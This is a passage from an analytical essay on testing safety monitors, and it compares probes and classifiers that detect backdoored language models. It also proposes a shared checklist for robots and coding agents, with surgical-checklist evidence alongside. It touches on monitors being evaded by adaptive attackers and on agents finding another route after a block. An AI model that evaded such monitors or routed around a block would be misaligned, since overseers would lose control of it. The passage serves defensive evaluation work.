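On Qwen2.5, the probe without a verdict request beats the output and text classifiers, including at a realistic attack rate, so it passes all four checks. But it does worse than the other probe on Gemma and Qwen3.5, even though Qwen3.5 belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5. On Gemma, it also misses slightly more backdoors than the output classifier. A team that changes its model therefore can't rely on the old ranking.

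These backdoors came from a stored collection, so nobody had designed them to evade the probes. Erramilli says a monitor that does well on them still has to pass a test against an attacker who adapts.

With small changes, the first two checks apply to robots. A team could check whether lidar distance or elapsed time is already enough, as a timer seemed to be on the hammer task.

### What different fields can share

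Definitions are the easiest thing to share. Collins and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often use "validation data" to mean the cases they tune a model on, while others use it to mean the cases they test the model on. A buyer who reads that a signal had a validation AUC of 0.90 needs to know which meaning the developer intended.

The steps can also follow the same order for robots and language models. A team needs labels before it can measure an AUC, and a threshold before it can test a gate. In both cases, it should write down the label, the baseline and the admission threshold before looking at any held-out results.

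A common record should give the numbers of failures, harmless cases and independent groups; the true and false positive rates with their intervals; and the versions of the system and the signal. Another team can then work out how many alarms would be true at its own base rate.

Time windows for labels have to differ between robots and language models. The robot needs its warning at least 0.7 seconds before a collision, while a deleted file may go unnoticed for a month. The harm from an error also varies, even for the same gate. A needless stop is a nuisance in an empty warehouse, but it could cause a fall if the robot is carrying a patient.

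### Should there be a common minimum?

Numerical cutoffs are harder to settle. The best argument for a common minimum, such as an AUC of 0.65, is that teams are bad judges of their own work. A team that has spent a year on a signal with an AUC of 0.61 will be tempted to decide that 0.60 is enough. A public minimum prevents this, lets buyers compare products, and takes a regulator less time to check than a long argument about costs.

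Limits that researchers set in advance can work. In another of Erramilli's experiments, the main measurements could begin only if the model identified the right answer among three candidates at least 95% of the time. The model scored 92.97%, so the run stopped.

The next version of the experiment kept the 95% limit but used only prompts that the model already answered correctly by a clear margin, which were about 85% of the new ones. Erramilli discloses this, and it suited the experiment's purpose, but a less careful team could use the same method to make a weak signal pass any cutoff. A checklist would therefore need to specify both the cutoff and the test cases.

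A bigger problem is that a cutoff on the AUC can reject useful signals and accept useless ones. Wang's two cutoffs already disagree with each other when failures are rare. A gate is worth having if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause, which means that

true positive rate / false positive rate > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × harm prevented per true alarm),

where p is the base rate. Suppose the robot would collide in one run in 1,000, and braking prevents a harm equal to 50 needless stops. The ratio then has to be above 999/50, or about 20.

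For the coding agent, suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive and preventing it is worth 2,000 reviews. If reviewers reject only 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, each true alarm saves the equivalent of 272 reviews on average and uses one. The detection rate then has to be more than 999/271, or about 3.7, times the false-alarm rate. If reviewers reject 90%, the required ratio falls to about 0.6, and even sending every command to a human would be worthwhile.

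A signal with an AUC of 0.65 would satisfy the common minimum but be useless to the robot. Under the normal model used earlier, it can reach a ratio of 20 only at a threshold so high that it catches fewer than one failure in a million. Xu's narrow script-error check would fail the minimum with an AUC of only 0.58, even though its ratio was about 52. That ratio is based on a single false alarm, so it could be far off.

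Buyers who compared products by AUC could also choose the wrong one. On Qwen3.5, the model's own rating had a slightly higher AUC than the text classifier but let through about three more backdoors.

A reasonable compromise is for all teams to share minimum requirements and set the rest themselves. Every signal's performance should have a confidence interval entirely above chance, and the signal should add information to a simple baseline. Each team should derive its own limits from its costs and base rate of failure, then give them to someone outside the team before testing begins. Teams with the same robot, the same speed limit and similar buildings could agree on the same limits, because their costs and failures would be similar.

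### Do checklists change outcomes?

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team confirms, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counts the instruments at the end. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

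Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after the change at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. After adjustment, the odds of death with the checklist were 0.91 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.80 to 1.03). This result is consistent with a moderate benefit, but not with the halving of deaths in the first study.

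Several explanations are plausible:

- **Weak evidence in the first study:** it had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching.
- **Less room for improvement:** Ontario's death rate was already low.
- **Too little time:** three months may not be long enough for surgical teams to change their habits.
- **Ticks without action:** Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a completed form doesn't show that anyone paused to check. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that this was the likely reason.

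The first study gives Leape's explanation some support. Its observers recorded six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so behaviour changed along with the paperwork.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) also found a benefit, using a stronger design in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the WHO checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can help when people follow it, and that making it compulsory doesn't ensure that they will.

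Reporting checklists have a similar record, even though complete reporting is a much easier goal than fewer deaths. Although the first version of TRIPOD came out in 2015, Collins and colleagues still cite many reviews that found prediction studies incompletely reported. Some of those studies may be older than the checklist. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) write in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know them well.

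In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for the planned sample size and for error and fairness analysis are blank. A blank row is better than a false tick because a reader can see what is missing, but it helps only if someone has the authority to hold up the project until the team fills the gap.

Every row of a safety-signal checklist should point to data or code that another person can run. The reviewer should recalculate at least one result from the raw records, choose some cases to relabel, and have the power to delay the release. NIST's framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. A reviewer who only reads the form would repeat the mistake that Leape saw in Ontario.

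### One checklist for a robot and a coding agent

The checklist below combines the five steps with the records that existing instruments call for. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it reduces harm. The numbers are examples that a team would replace with its own.

| Step | Robot | Coding agent | Evidence that counts as a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the use | A collision predictor reads lidar, and the robot brakes when the score is high. Top speed is 2 metres per second. | A second model scores each command, and a human reviews those with high scores. The agent can't edit the scores, the log or the settings. | The tested version differs from the one for release, or the system can alter its own score. |
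| 1. Label | Contact with a person or object, from a bumper sensor and video. Only scores from at least 0.7 seconds before contact count. | Damage nobody asked for. Two people who can't see the scores judge each case a month later. | The label comes from the signal or the gate, or the judges often disagree. |
| 2. Test | At least 100 staged collisions, in buildings that were not in the training data. The baseline is lidar distance. | Repeated attempts at the same tasks, in repositories that were not in the training data. The baseline is a list of forbidden commands. | The lower end of the interval is below the admission threshold, or the signal adds nothing detectable to the baseline. |
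| 3. Set the threshold | Brake when the calibrated risk of a collision is above 2%, because a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. | Rank commands by risk times severity, with a cutoff that sends about 100 a day to reviewers. | The team chose the threshold on the test cases, or the gate exceeds its limit on misses in one building or for one type of command. |
| 4. Test the intervention | Run the same simulated scenes with the gate, without it, and with braking at a fixed distance. Count collisions and completed trips. | Plant dangerous commands in a sandbox. Count those that reviewers let through, the damage, and the tasks completed. | The interval for the reduction in harm includes zero, a simpler response does as well, or too few tasks get finished. |
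| 5. Monitor | Count collisions that the gate missed, review random low-scoring runs and test the brakes. The fallback is a lower speed with fixed-distance braking. | Review random allowed and blocked commands, and rerun saved ones daily. The fallback is read-only access. | Misses exceed the limit, nobody is responsible for responding to a warning, or nobody has tested the fallback. |

Each row should be marked pass, fail or not run, in line with Xu's advice on logging skipped checks. The worst row should decide the overall result, as in the ML Test Score, because an excellent AUC can't make up for a gate that nobody monitors.

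If a planner or training process will use the signal as a penalty, the second row must also include a comparison of options from the same starting point, and the team must repeat the second and fourth rows with the new system.

Each failed check should lead to a specific repair. If the label is wrong, the team has to start again, because every later result depends on the label. If the signal passes the second row but the intervention fails the fourth, a better classifier probably won't help, and the team should change what happens after an alarm. If the signal fails the second row because the team has too few examples of failure, the team should stage more before abandoning the signal.

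Based on Wang's published results for the robot, the uncertainty signal fails the second row of the checklist. The minimum lidar reading passes the association part of that row, but it can't be fully checked against the fourth row without a count of completed trips.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fill part of the other column. The 83% detection rate of its two-stage reviewer comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% interval is about 70% to 91%. If the team's limit on misses were 20%, this sample would be too small to show whether the reviewer meets it. The fourth row would also need a measure of the damage done with and without the reviewer, because an agent can try another way after a command is blocked.
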